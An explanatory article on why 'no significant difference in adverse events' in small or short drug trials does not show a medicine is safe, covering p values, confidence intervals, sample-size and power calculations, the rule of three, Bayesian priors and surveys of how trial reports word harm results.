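# Non-significant harm results in underpowered drug trials, and what they say about safety

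## What does "no significant difference in adverse events" mean?

Most clinical trials of new medicines are designed to learn whether the medicine works. Investigators also record the medical problems that patients have during the trial, and the published report often summarizes them with a phrase such as "no significant difference in adverse events." The phrase means that a statistical test did not find a significant difference in these problems between the groups being compared. It does not show that the drug is safe, because in a trial with few adverse events the test will often give the same result whether the drug is harmless or dangerous.

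### The trial and the events

In a two-arm randomized trial, investigators randomly assign each patient to receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, often a placebo, which looks like the drug but has no active ingredient. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, illness and everything else that affects health, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would readily produce, the drug is the likely cause.

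An adverse event is any unwanted medical event during the trial, from a headache to a death, whether or not the drug caused it. A harm is an unwanted effect of the drug. People have heart attacks without taking any drug, at a frequency called the base rate, and a doctor can seldom tell whether the drug caused a particular heart attack. Investigators therefore compare how often the event happens in each group.

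Trial reports differ in what they compare. Some count each kind of event separately, while others give only the number of patients who had any adverse event. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), a guideline for trial reports, cautions that grouping can obscure an important harm by combining it with lesser ones, such as bleeding with bruising. If 300 patients in each group report an adverse event, mostly headaches and colds, a rise in heart attacks from 2 to 4 barely changes the totals.

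### Testing 4 heart attacks against 2

Suppose that 1,000 patients take a new drug and 1,000 take placebo, and 4 patients on the drug and 2 on placebo have heart attacks. The relative risk is the event rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. Here it is 0.4% divided by 0.2%, or 2, which taken at face value means that the drug doubles the risk.

Six heart attacks are very few, though, and chance alone could have split them unevenly. To calculate how likely that is, statisticians start with a null hypothesis, usually that the drug has no effect. If that is true, each heart attack was as likely to occur in one group as in the other, like the toss of a coin. Of the 64 equally likely sequences of six tosses, 44 give a split at least as uneven as 4 to 2, in either direction. This proportion, about 0.69, is the p value, which is the probability of a result at least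 as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the one observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation are correct. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p value is 0.05 or less, so the report would describe the difference in heart attacks as non-significant.

A P value is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a probability calculated from an assumption cannot also be the probability of that assumption. A P value of 0.69 therefore does not mean that the drug has a 69% chance of being harmless.

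A statistical test can give a false positive (type I error), which is a significant result when the drug has no effect, or a false negative (type II error), which is a non-significant result when the drug does have one. Power is the chance that a planned study will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real, so a study with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five. ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the usual limits as 5% for false positives and 10% to 20% for false negatives. A study is underpowered if it is too small to have a good chance, conventionally 80%, of detecting an effect that would matter.

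The coin tosses show how weak the example is. With six heart attacks in all, only a split of 6 to 0 is significant, since chance produces it about 3% of the time. Even 5 to 1 is not, at 22%. Now imagine a drug that quadruples the risk. Each heart attack then has a four in five chance of occurring in the drug group, and all six occur there only about 26% of the time. Among trials that end with six heart attacks, roughly three in four would miss a drug this dangerous. (Planners have to work out power before they know how many events will occur, which takes a different calculation.)

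### What else fits the same data

Statisticians can test hypotheses other than no effect. Greenland and colleagues describe how to test a range of effect sizes against the same data while keeping the other assumptions fixed. The table does this for 4 heart attacks against 2. It uses a standard approximate formula, which gives a p value of 0.42 for no effect, whereas the coin-toss calculation gave 0.69. Methods often disagree when counts are this small, but both figures are far above 0.05.

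| True relative risk | What the drug would be doing | p value, given 4 against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Preventing three in four heart attacks | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | Halving the risk | 0.11 |
| 1 | Nothing | 0.42 |
| 2 | Doubling the risk | 1.00 |
| 4 | Quadrupling the risk | 0.42 |
| 10 | Raising the risk tenfold | 0.06 |
| 20 | Raising the risk twentyfold | 0.01 |

The trial's data best fit a doubling of heart attack risk, but the hypotheses of no effect and of a quadrupled risk both have a p value of 0.42. So a p value this far above 0.05 is no more reason to accept that the drug does nothing than to accept that it quadruples the risk.

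The 95% confidence interval contains all the effect sizes whose p value is above 0.05. Its calculation uses the logarithm of the relative risk, which is 0.69 for a relative risk of 2. The standard error, which measures how much that logarithm varies by chance, is the square root of 1/4 − 1/1,000 + 1/2 − 1/1,000, or 0.86. Nearly all of it comes from the two small event counts, so the 2,000 patients hardly affect it. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from 0.69, then converting back from logarithms, gives an interval from about 0.4 to 11.

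If the base rate is 2 heart attacks per 1,000 people, a drug at the bottom of the interval prevents slightly more than one heart attack for every 1,000 people who take it, while a drug at the top causes about 20 extra, or one for every 50 people. The data are reasonably compatible with both a protective drug and one that no regulator would knowingly leave on sale for a minor complaint. Even this range depends on the assumptions behind it. The 95% refers to how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true value over many valid studies, and Greenland and colleagues stress that it is not the probability that any one interval does.

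Real trials, even large ones, produce similar figures. Junqueira and colleagues reproduce results from a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, in which more than 4,700 patients took the drug and about as many took placebo. Ten patients on albiglutide and 7 on placebo developed pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The relative risk was 1.43, with an interval from 0.54 to 3.75, so the drug could have nearly halved the risk or nearly quadrupled it. Injection-site reactions occurred in 86 patients on albiglutide and 29 on placebo, and the interval, from 1.95 to 4.51, left little doubt that the drug caused them. The trial therefore gave clear evidence about a common, mild harm but very little about a rare, serious one.

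### Absence of evidence

The best-known statement of the error is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note in the BMJ by the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995). They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has shown only "an absence of evidence of a difference." In the example, 4 heart attacks against 2 is weak evidence about the drug in any direction, and weak evidence of harm is not evidence that the drug is safe.

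Their examples concern benefits. One trial compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection that seals blood vessels, in patients bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real, and about the same chance if there was no difference, so whether the result was significant carried almost no information. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

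Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but the combined results showed that the treatment cut deaths by 22%. By then, doctors had been slow for years to appreciate this benefit. A harm can go undetected in the same way. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but combining them by a standard method gives a p value of 0.01.

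Statisticians who disagree about significance testing agree that a non-significant result does not show that there is no difference. Some critics want to abandon the label "significant", partly because people misread "not significant" as "no difference". *Statistical significance and its critics*, which defends significance testing, calls this misreading a well-known fallacy and proposes to keep the tests and explain the fallacy better. People still make the mistake after three decades of such explanation. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, still reminds biologists that a conventional p value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

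### Why the error matters more for harms

Investigators choose the size of a trial to answer its main question, which is nearly always about benefit. Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2021) explain in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* that harms are rarely the primary outcome, and that trials for regulatory approval often enroll too few patients for too short a time to detect any but the most common harms. According to the FDA's guideline, even late-stage trials "generally lack power in this respect." Part of this problem is unavoidable, because a drug may cause harms that nobody has thought of, and investigators can't plan a sample size for those.

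The burden of proof also differs between benefits and harms. For benefits, the null hypothesis is that the drug does not work, and the company has to produce evidence against it. A false negative may deprive patients of a useful medicine, but the rule protects them from useless ones. Altman and Bland wrote in 1995 that it is usually reasonable not to accept a new treatment without such evidence. They doubted that a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake, as with the possible transmission of BSE (mad cow disease) from cattle. When the null hypothesis is that a drug causes no heart attacks, anyone who suspects that it does has to produce the evidence. A false negative then makes a harmful drug look safe, and people keep taking it.

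The FDA's guideline notes that sponsors, the companies or institutions that run trials, have an interest in keeping the false-negative rate for their main question as low as feasible. This is because missing a benefit can cause a product to fail, whereas missing a harm does not cause the sponsor that immediate damage.

Trials can also produce false alarms about harm. A trial may track dozens of kinds of adverse event, and if investigators test 20 of them at the 0.05 level, they should expect about one false positive from a drug that causes none of them. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring smaller p values, but that further reduces the power to detect real harms. The guideline allows such corrections for harm data but notes that false negatives are usually the greater concern. That priority seems right for a rare and serious event in a trial of ordinary size.

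Junqueira and colleagues advise investigators to avoid the word "safe" because it can suggest that a treatment causes no harm when the trial has not shown this.

### Does the search for benefits hide harms?

Stegenga (2016), a philosopher of science, argues in *Hollow Hunt for Harms* that trials have low power to detect harms partly because investigators routinely increase the power to detect benefits in ways that reduce the power to detect harms.

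His main example is the choice of patients. Investigators look for people who are likely to respond to the drug and who resemble one another, because a benefit is easier to detect when there is less variation from other sources. They commonly exclude the elderly, people with other diseases and people who take other medicines. These are often the patients a drug is most likely to hurt. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can damage muscle, and the risk is higher in women, older people and those with conditions such as kidney disease. In some trials, investigators also give everyone the drug for a short period before the comparison begins, then drop those who do badly on it.

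Trials can also miss harms because they are too small or too short. Investigators generally recruit only as many patients, and follow them only for as long, as they need to test for benefit. Some antidepressant trials last only weeks. Methylphenidate (Ritalin), a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, can stunt children's growth by as much as 2 cm, and researchers found this only three years after treatment began.

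Patient selection involves a clearer trade-off between detecting benefits and detecting harms than other design choices do. Excluding frail patients can make a benefit easier to detect and a harm harder to detect. A larger or longer trial would generally make both easier to detect, and the main obstacle is money. Stegenga thinks randomized trials could find harms reliably if investigators made them larger and longer and designed them to detect harms. He also grants that exclusions have an ethical basis, since they keep vulnerable people away from an untested drug.

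Selecting healthy participants also creates a problem that a larger trial can't fix. Enrolling more of them narrows the confidence interval only for the risk in people like them. A trial of 50,000 healthy volunteers could measure their risk of muscle damage quite precisely and still reveal little about the risk to an 80-year-old with failing kidneys.

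## How large must a trial be to detect an uncommon harm?

Before a trial begins, investigators can calculate how many patients they need to detect a harm of a given size. To detect a doubling in the risk of an event that normally affects 1 person in 1,000, they need about 23,500 patients on the drug and the same number on placebo. Most new drugs have been tested on fewer than a tenth of that number when they go on sale.

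### The sample-size formula

Julious and Campbell (2012), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, give a standard formula for comparing the proportion of patients who have an event in two groups of equal size:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, p₁ is the base rate, and p₂ is the rate on the drug that the investigators want to detect. The denominator is the square of the difference between the two rates, so a small difference requires a very large trial. The expression in square brackets measures how much outcomes vary from patient to patient.

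The value of z₁ depends on the significance cut-off, and z₂ depends on the power. With a two-sided cut-off of 0.05, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so z₁ is 1.96. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of trials would fall below the cut-off by chance, and power would be 50%. Power reaches 80% when the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors larger, so z₂ is 0.84. This makes (z₁ + z₂)² about 7.85.

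For a rise from 1% to 2%, the expression in brackets is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001. Dividing the first by the second gives 295, and multiplying that by 7.85 gives about 2,300 patients per group. The table shows the number needed per group for other base rates and relative risks, all at 80% power.

| Base rate | Risk rises by half | Risk doubles | Risk triples | Risk rises fivefold |
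|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,700 per group | 2,300 | 770 | 280 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78,000 | 23,500 | 7,800 | 2,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 785,000 | 235,000 | 78,000 | 29,000 |

A trial's power depends mainly on the number of events. To detect a doubled risk, investigators need about 23 events in the placebo group and 47 in the drug group. If the base rate is a tenth as high, they have to enroll about ten times as many people to see that many events.

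The same formula can be used to estimate the power of a trial of a given size. Suppose that a trial has 300 patients per group and the drug raises the risk of an event from 1% to 2%. The standard error is the square root of 0.0295/300, or about 1 percentage point. The true difference is therefore about one standard error, but a significant result requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. Only about 17% of such trials would find a significant difference, even though the drug doubles the risk. That estimate is too high, because the investigators would expect only 3 events on placebo and 6 on the drug. At such small counts, the coin-toss calculation used earlier for heart attacks is more reliable, and it gives a power of about 9%.

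### When no patient has the event

If no patient taking a drug has a particular event, the observed rate is zero, but the true risk may not be. The rule of three gives an upper bound on that risk.

Suppose that each patient has the same probability p of having the event. One patient avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent patients all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the risk at which such a run of luck would happen only 5% of the time:

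(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If none of 100 patients has the event, the upper bound on p is about 3%, and if none of 3,000 does, it is about 0.1%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known in 1983 with their paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline with no fatal accidents. The same arithmetic applies to an AI test that finds no harmful outputs.

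Twelve years later, surgeons were taking up keyhole surgery and reporting series of operations without a death or even a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Eypasch's team collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died because of an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The team therefore called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare keyhole surgery the best way to remove an appendix based on a single series.

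The rule holds only under certain conditions:

- Patients' outcomes must be independent. If one badly trained team causes most of the injuries, 300 operations by a good team reveal little about the risk elsewhere.
- The sample should include more than about 30 patients, although the error is small even at 20, where Eypasch and colleagues compare the rule's 15% with an exact figure of 14%.
- Investigators must have looked for the event and waited long enough for it to happen. A thousand patients followed for a week give no useful bound on a cancer that takes years to develop.

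The 3/n figure is also a one-sided 95% bound, which allows a 5% chance that the bound falls below the true rate. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of this, and gets 3.6% instead of 3% for 100 patients with no events. If one event occurs, the one-sided bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

People sometimes treat the upper bound as if it were the likely risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell companies in their guidance to use the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect found only after the drug went on sale. This can make the side effect look more common than it is. If none of 1,500 trial patients had it, the rule gives 1 in 500, even if the true risk is 1 in 100,000.

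The opposite mistake is to read too much into the zero. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the risk when n cases produce no events. In one example, a hospital has 2 complications in about 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%, then introduces an X-ray check and has none in the next 125. The formula gives 0.32%, and they take this to suggest that the check reduced the risk. But even if the risk had stayed at 0.4%, there would be about a 61% chance of no complications in 125 insertions, so the zero is very weak evidence that the check helped.

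### Adding what doctors already know

The rule of three uses only data from the patients in the study, although doctors often know something about similar treatments. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that an estimate should include this knowledge. It reworks an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about contrast agents, which make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for its risk, which is 12 times the known risk of the standard agent.

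A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which describes how probable each possible risk seemed before the study. Winkler and colleagues suppose that the new agent's risk averages 0.15%, like the old agent's, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.75%. They represent this with a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of earlier patients with and without the reaction. The counts here are 0.042 and 27.96, so the prior carries as much weight as 28 patients. They then add the 167 new patients to the count of patients without the reaction. The average risk falls to 0.02%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

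Most of the gap between 1.8% and 0.11% comes from the prior. Even if the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would have the reaction. The beta distribution used here also puts more than half of its probability on risks below one in 100 million, which amounts to assuming that the new agent probably doesn't cause the reaction at all. When Winkler and colleagues kept the prior's average at 0.15% but varied its weight, the 95% figure changed considerably, though it never exceeded 0.4%.

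When a trial records no events, the upper limit on the risk depends heavily on the prior, even if analysts choose one meant to express no opinion. A prior that treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives almost the same limit as the rule of three, but other common priors give smaller limits, some of them close to zero. These priors would give similar answers if the trial had recorded many events.

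The Bayesian objection is strongest when a new drug closely resembles older ones with a long record. For a new kind of drug or an unexpected harm, there is little prior knowledge to add, and the rule of three at least shows what the trial itself has ruled out.

### Seeing a case and showing an excess

If none of 3,000 patients has an event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 for the risk. That bound is most useful for a harm that almost never occurs without the drug. When the harm also occurs without the drug, investigators have to compare rates between groups, and they need 47,000 patients in all to detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

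Suppose a drug causes toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which the skin comes off in sheets, in 1 of every 1,000 patients. If 3,000 patients take the drug, there is a 95% chance that at least one will develop the condition. Doctors would ordinarily expect no cases among 3,000 people, so two or three would be strong evidence against the drug even without a placebo group.

Suppose instead that the drug causes one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients, and that 1% would have had a heart attack anyway. Among 3,000 patients, investigators would expect about 33 heart attacks instead of 30. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.1% with 80% power, they would need about 163,000 patients per group. The drug harms one in 1,000 patients in both cases, but detecting the extra heart attacks takes a trial more than 100 times as large.

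If the number of extra cases stays the same, a higher base rate makes them harder to detect. Common events need smaller trials in the table above because it compares equal relative risks, and a drug that doubles a common risk causes far more extra cases than one that doubles a rare risk.

*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. About 36 of every 10,000 patients in the comparison group had a heart attack, and the drug appeared to raise the risk by about 43%. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a single trial would need roughly 30,000 patients per group to detect such an increase. Regulators can't count on doctors' reports of suspected side effects to detect such harms either. Duijnhoven and colleagues point out that these reports can reveal rare effects but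 not common illnesses that take a long time to appear, because a doctor has to suspect the drug before reporting it.

The base rate also affected the plan for a safety study of the painkiller methoxyflurane, described in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.4 per 1,000 for the rate of those problems. But the investigators expected about 16 patients to have them, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

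### What the international guideline can reveal

*ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (European Medicines Agency, 1995), an international guideline, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to take such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year.

The next table gives the chance that groups of these sizes will include at least one case of a harm, assuming the harm appears while the patients are taking the drug.

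| How often the drug causes the harm | 1,500 patients | 300 patients (six months) | 100 patients (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99% | 95% | 63% |
| 1 in 500 | 95% | 45% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 26% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 3% | 1% |

A program of this size will therefore probably detect a distinctive, early harm that affects 1 patient in 500 but miss one that affects 1 in 10,000. Under the guideline, developers are not expected to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

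Harms that also occur without the drug are much harder to detect. If all 1,500 patients took part in placebo-controlled trials, with another 1,500 on placebo, investigators would have 80% power to detect a rise in risk from 1% to about 2.3%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the drug would have to raise the risk nearly eightfold for the same power. The guideline provides for larger trials when there is concern that a drug may add to an already significant rate of illness or death, but that concern has to arise before the trial begins.

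Harms that take months to appear are even harder to find, because fewer patients take the drug for that long and the longer studies often have no placebo group. The guideline briefly explains its figures of 300 and 100 patients, although Duijnhoven and colleagues write that it gives no reasons for them. The figure of 100 is based on the rule of three: if none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction in a year, the true rate is probably no more than 3%. This is weak reassurance about a drug for a condition that isn't life-threatening. If a drug seriously harmed 2% of its users each year, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no serious harm among 100 patients in a year.

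The guideline has not changed since 1995, and the typical number of people studied before approval has changed little. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people studied was 1,787 for ordinary medicines, close to the 1,708 that Duijnhoven and colleagues found for 2000 to 2010. For medicines for rare diseases, it was only 333.

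Bouwman and colleagues also report that the share of long-term medicines falling short of the guideline rose from 20% to 46%. Much of this rise seems to come from how the studies counted medicines with missing six-month figures. The earlier study assumed they met the guideline, while the later one counted them as falling short. Under the earlier assumption, 29 of the later study's 154 medicines (about 19%) fell short, so there is little sign that compliance has worsened.

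Duijnhoven and colleagues propose that 1,000 to 1,500 patients should take a long-term medicine for the longer periods. If 1,500 took it for a year without a case of some distinctive harm, the upper bound on the risk of that harm would fall from 3% to 0.2%. But investigators would still need 23,500 patients per group to detect a doubling of risk from 1 in 1,000.

Larger trials would also cost more and delay useful drugs, so Duijnhoven and colleagues see a bigger role for studies of patients in ordinary care after approval. These can include hundreds of thousands of people, but without random assignment, patients who take a drug may differ from those who don't. Qureshi and colleagues give the example of hormone therapy after menopause. Observational studies had suggested that it did not harm the heart, but large randomized trials later found more cardiovascular events among the women who took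 it.

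## How often are harm results too imprecise, and how are they interpreted?

Surveys of published drug trials suggest that most comparisons of adverse events come from trials with little chance of finding a significant difference. In one survey of leading medical journals, nearly half of the drug trial reports still included significance tests for these differences. Investigators often describe a non-significant result as if it showed no difference, and experiments suggest that many researchers read it that way too. Most of the evidence on how non-significant results are described and read concerns benefits, though, so it applies to harms only indirectly.

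### Power to detect adverse events

In 2013, researchers examined 12 published trials of five commonly prescribed medicines: the antipsychotic risperidone, the antidepressant sertraline, the dementia drug donepezil, the osteoporosis drug strontium ranelate and an extended-release form of the painkiller tramadol. For each adverse event in each trial, they calculated the trial's power to detect the observed difference between the drug and placebo. Power was below 80% for 122 of the 150 adverse events (81%). In six of the 12 trials, it was below 80% for every adverse event reported.

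The trials were often underpowered even for common adverse events. They had enough power for 10 of the 19 events that affected at least 10% of patients, 18 of the 106 that affected between 1% and 10%, and none of the remaining 25.

Statisticians dispute this way of calculating power, because a calculation based on the observed difference largely restates the p value. If a drug does not cause headaches, the observed difference in headaches will usually be small, so even a large trial will seem to lack power by this method. The drugs probably did not cause all 122 adverse events, so the 81% is not the share of important harms that these trials would have missed.

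Tsang, Colley and Lynd (2009) raised the same concern about harms four years earlier in *Inadequate statistical power to detect clinically significant differences in adverse event rates*. They cite about 15 older papers on low power or false negatives in fields including hand surgery, psychiatry and dermatology, starting with a 1978 survey of 71 "negative" trials.

One can also choose a harm that would matter and calculate whether a trial of typical size could detect it. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019), the largest survey of harm results described here, reviewed 184 drug trials published in the BMJ, JAMA, the Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine between September 2015 and September 2016. All had a benefit as their main outcome. The median trial had 556 patients and followed them for a year.

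If such a trial has two groups of 278, the sample-size formula gives it more than a 90% chance of detecting an adverse event that doubles from 10% to 20%. For a doubling from 5% to 10%, the chance is about 60%. For a doubling from 1% to 2%, the formula gives about 16%, which is an overestimate because so few events would occur. Three-quarters of the trials had no more than about 1,700 patients, and even a trial of that size has at best a 40% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 2%. A typical trial in a leading journal can therefore detect a large increase in a common side effect but will probably miss a doubling of an uncommon one.

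### What trial reports tell readers about harms

Phillips and colleagues also recorded how each report presented its adverse events:

| What the report did | Share of 184 reports |
|---|---|
| Described a planned analysis of adverse events in its methods | 31% |
| Gave significance tests for some or all yes-or-no adverse events | 47% |
| Gave differences between groups with 95% confidence intervals for some or all of them | 20% |
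| Presented only some of the adverse events that investigators had collected | 89% |
| Included a rule for stopping the trial because of harm | 3% |

The reports were therefore more than twice as likely to give a p value for an adverse event as a confidence interval. Only three of the reports that tested adverse events corrected for the number of tests, so the others risked false alarms as well as missed harms.

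One trial in the survey tested the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel in 171 patients after a procedure to close a hole in the heart. Fourteen patients on clopidogrel (16.7%) and 19 on placebo (21.8%) had at least one adverse event (p = 0.44). The investigators concluded that there was no significant increase in adverse events. But the confidence interval for the difference ran from 17 percentage points lower on clopidogrel to 6.6 points higher. At the upper bound, the drug would cause an adverse event in one extra patient out of every 15.

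Phillips and colleagues put this trial's power at 13%, again using the observed difference. Even if clopidogrel had raised the rate of adverse events by 10 percentage points, from 22% to 32%, an increase that would worry doctors, the trial would have had only roughly a 30% chance of a significant result.

Many reports also left out information that readers would need to judge uncommon harms. About a quarter of them selected adverse events by frequency, for example by listing only those that affected more than a certain percentage of patients in either group. This can exclude rare but serious events. In another quarter, readers could not tell whether there had been no serious adverse events or the authors had omitted them.

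Some reports gave only totals. In a trial of painkillers for young children with asthma, there were 6 serious adverse events on acetaminophen and 12 on ibuprofen. If the groups were equal in size and each event happened to a different child, the coin-toss calculation gives a p value of 0.24, so twice as many serious adverse events would count as "no significant difference."

Half of the trials compared the drug with another active treatment, which creates a different problem. If both treatments cause the same harm equally often, the rates will match however many patients take part.

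According to Phillips and colleagues, many reports described the treatment as "well tolerated" or as having a good safety profile, often based on significance tests that the investigators had not planned. Phillips and colleagues do not say how many reports did this. Their survey is about a decade old. It covers journals with statistical reviewers and high standards, so practice elsewhere at the time was probably no better.

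### How investigators word non-significant results

Research on low power and on how results are worded has mostly dealt with benefits. Moher (1994), in *Statistical power, sample size, and their reporting in randomized controlled trials*, found that most trials with negative results were too small to detect a relative difference of 25% or 50%, and that this had not changed over time. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions for mood, anxiety, and psychotic disorders* finds that the median power of psychiatric trials has risen somewhat but is still far below 80%, and suggests that investigators plan trials as if very large effects were realistic. A trial too small to detect the benefit it was designed for will usually be even less able to detect an uncommon harm.

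Investigators seldom acknowledge that a trial with a non-significant result might have been underpowered. *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index to Statistically Nonsignificant Randomized Clinical Trial Results* examined 167 trials in three leading journals whose main result was non-significant, and the investigators acknowledged this possibility in 49 of them (29%). Some of the other trials were large enough not to need the caveat, since the largest had almost 32,000 patients, but half of the trials had fewer than 1,000.

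The closest study of wording is by Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*. They took 50 trials from the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA, the BMJ and the Annals of Internal Medicine, published between 2017 and 2020, in which the main outcome was non-significant. Two of them independently classified the conclusion of each abstract:

| Conclusion of the abstract | Trials | Typical wording |
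|---|---|---|
| No difference between treatments | 28 | "did not improve", "no effect" |
| No significant difference, without further interpretation | 19 | "did not differ significantly" |
| One treatment is better | 2 | "results in less severe" bleeding |
| Inconclusive | 1 | The interval includes a difference that matters |

Forty-eight of the 50 abstracts gave the confidence interval needed for a more careful interpretation, but only one used it.

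One of Hemming and colleagues' examples is ORBITA, a trial in 230 patients with angina, or chest pain from narrowed heart arteries. It compared a procedure to widen the arteries with a placebo procedure. Patients who had the real procedure could exercise for 16.6 seconds longer than those who had the placebo, with a confidence interval from 8.9 seconds shorter to 42 seconds longer. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which lies well inside that interval. They nevertheless wrote in the abstract that the procedure did not increase exercise time more than a placebo did.

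Hemming and colleagues prefer the way the RIGHT-2 investigators interpreted their result. The trial tested glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that widens blood vessels, in 1,149 patients soon after a suspected stroke. The odds ratio, a measure similar to relative risk, was 1.25 for a poor outcome, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.60 and a p value of 0.08. The investigators explained that the interval ran from a trivial benefit to an important hazard, rather than just reporting no significant difference, and they called for more randomized evidence.

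The 28 conclusions of no difference may have been fair where the confidence interval excluded every difference large enough to matter, but Hemming and colleagues did not check this. The 19 abstracts that reported no significant difference were accurate, but Hemming and colleagues object that readers learn little from this wording about the size of effect that remains possible. They suggest the wording persists because investigators, editors and doctors all want definite answers, and because some editors insist on "non-significant" to stop authors from exaggerating borderline results.

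The same wording is riskier when it describes harms, because it can make a dangerous drug look safe. One of the 28 abstracts used the phrase "similar rates of safety and efficacy," which covers both harms and benefits.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, can repeat the error on a larger scale. *Colchicine in Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* pools five trials of this anti-inflammatory drug. There were 3,183 serious adverse events among 9,185 patients on colchicine and 3,197 among 9,151 in the comparison groups. The pooled relative risk was 1.14, with an interval from 0.43 to 2.97, and the analysis concludes that the drug "did not increase" serious adverse events.

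The trials recorded more than 6,000 events, so chance explains little of that interval's width. Most of the width comes from disagreement between the trials, one of which defined serious adverse events more narrowly and recorded none in its comparison group. The nearly equal totals are somewhat reassuring about serious adverse events overall, but the interval includes almost a tripling of risk, so we cannot say without qualification that the drug did not increase them.

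*Efficacy and safety of denosumab compared with conventional medications in the treatment of osteoporosis* more cautiously calls the existing evidence inconclusive, estimating that 56,500 patients would be needed to detect a difference in serious adverse events. This is a demanding standard. About 20% of patients in the comparison groups had a serious adverse event, and by the formula given earlier, 56,500 patients are enough to detect a rise to about 21%. Far fewer would be enough to detect a large increase.

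### How researchers read the p value

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, tested whether researchers judge evidence by whether the p value falls above or below 0.05. They described imaginary studies with different p values to researchers in medicine, epidemiology, psychology, economics and other fields, including some who had published in the New England Journal of Medicine. A substantial majority treated the evidence as either present or absent, depending on whether the result was significant.

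Researchers were asked about an imaginary study in which cancer patients wrote every day about either their own blessings or other people's misfortunes. Those who wrote about their blessings lived for an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis, and the others lived for 7.5 months. The researchers had to choose the most accurate summary from four options, which were that the patients who wrote about their blessings lived longer on average, that they lived less long, that there was no difference, or that it was impossible to determine. The first option was correct whatever the p value, because 8.2 is greater than 7.5, but researchers were much more likely to choose it when the p value was below 0.05.

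The pattern was much the same when every option referred explicitly to the patients in the study, which suggests that it didn't arise just because researchers took the question to be about patients in general.

In another question, researchers had to judge whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on Drug A than on Drug B. In the imaginary trial, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, and there had been no earlier studies. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, argue that the answer should be yes at every p value in the experiment. If neither drug seemed better beforehand, the probability that Drug A is better is 1 minus half the p value, which is 99.5% when the p value is 0.01 and 87% when it is 0.26.

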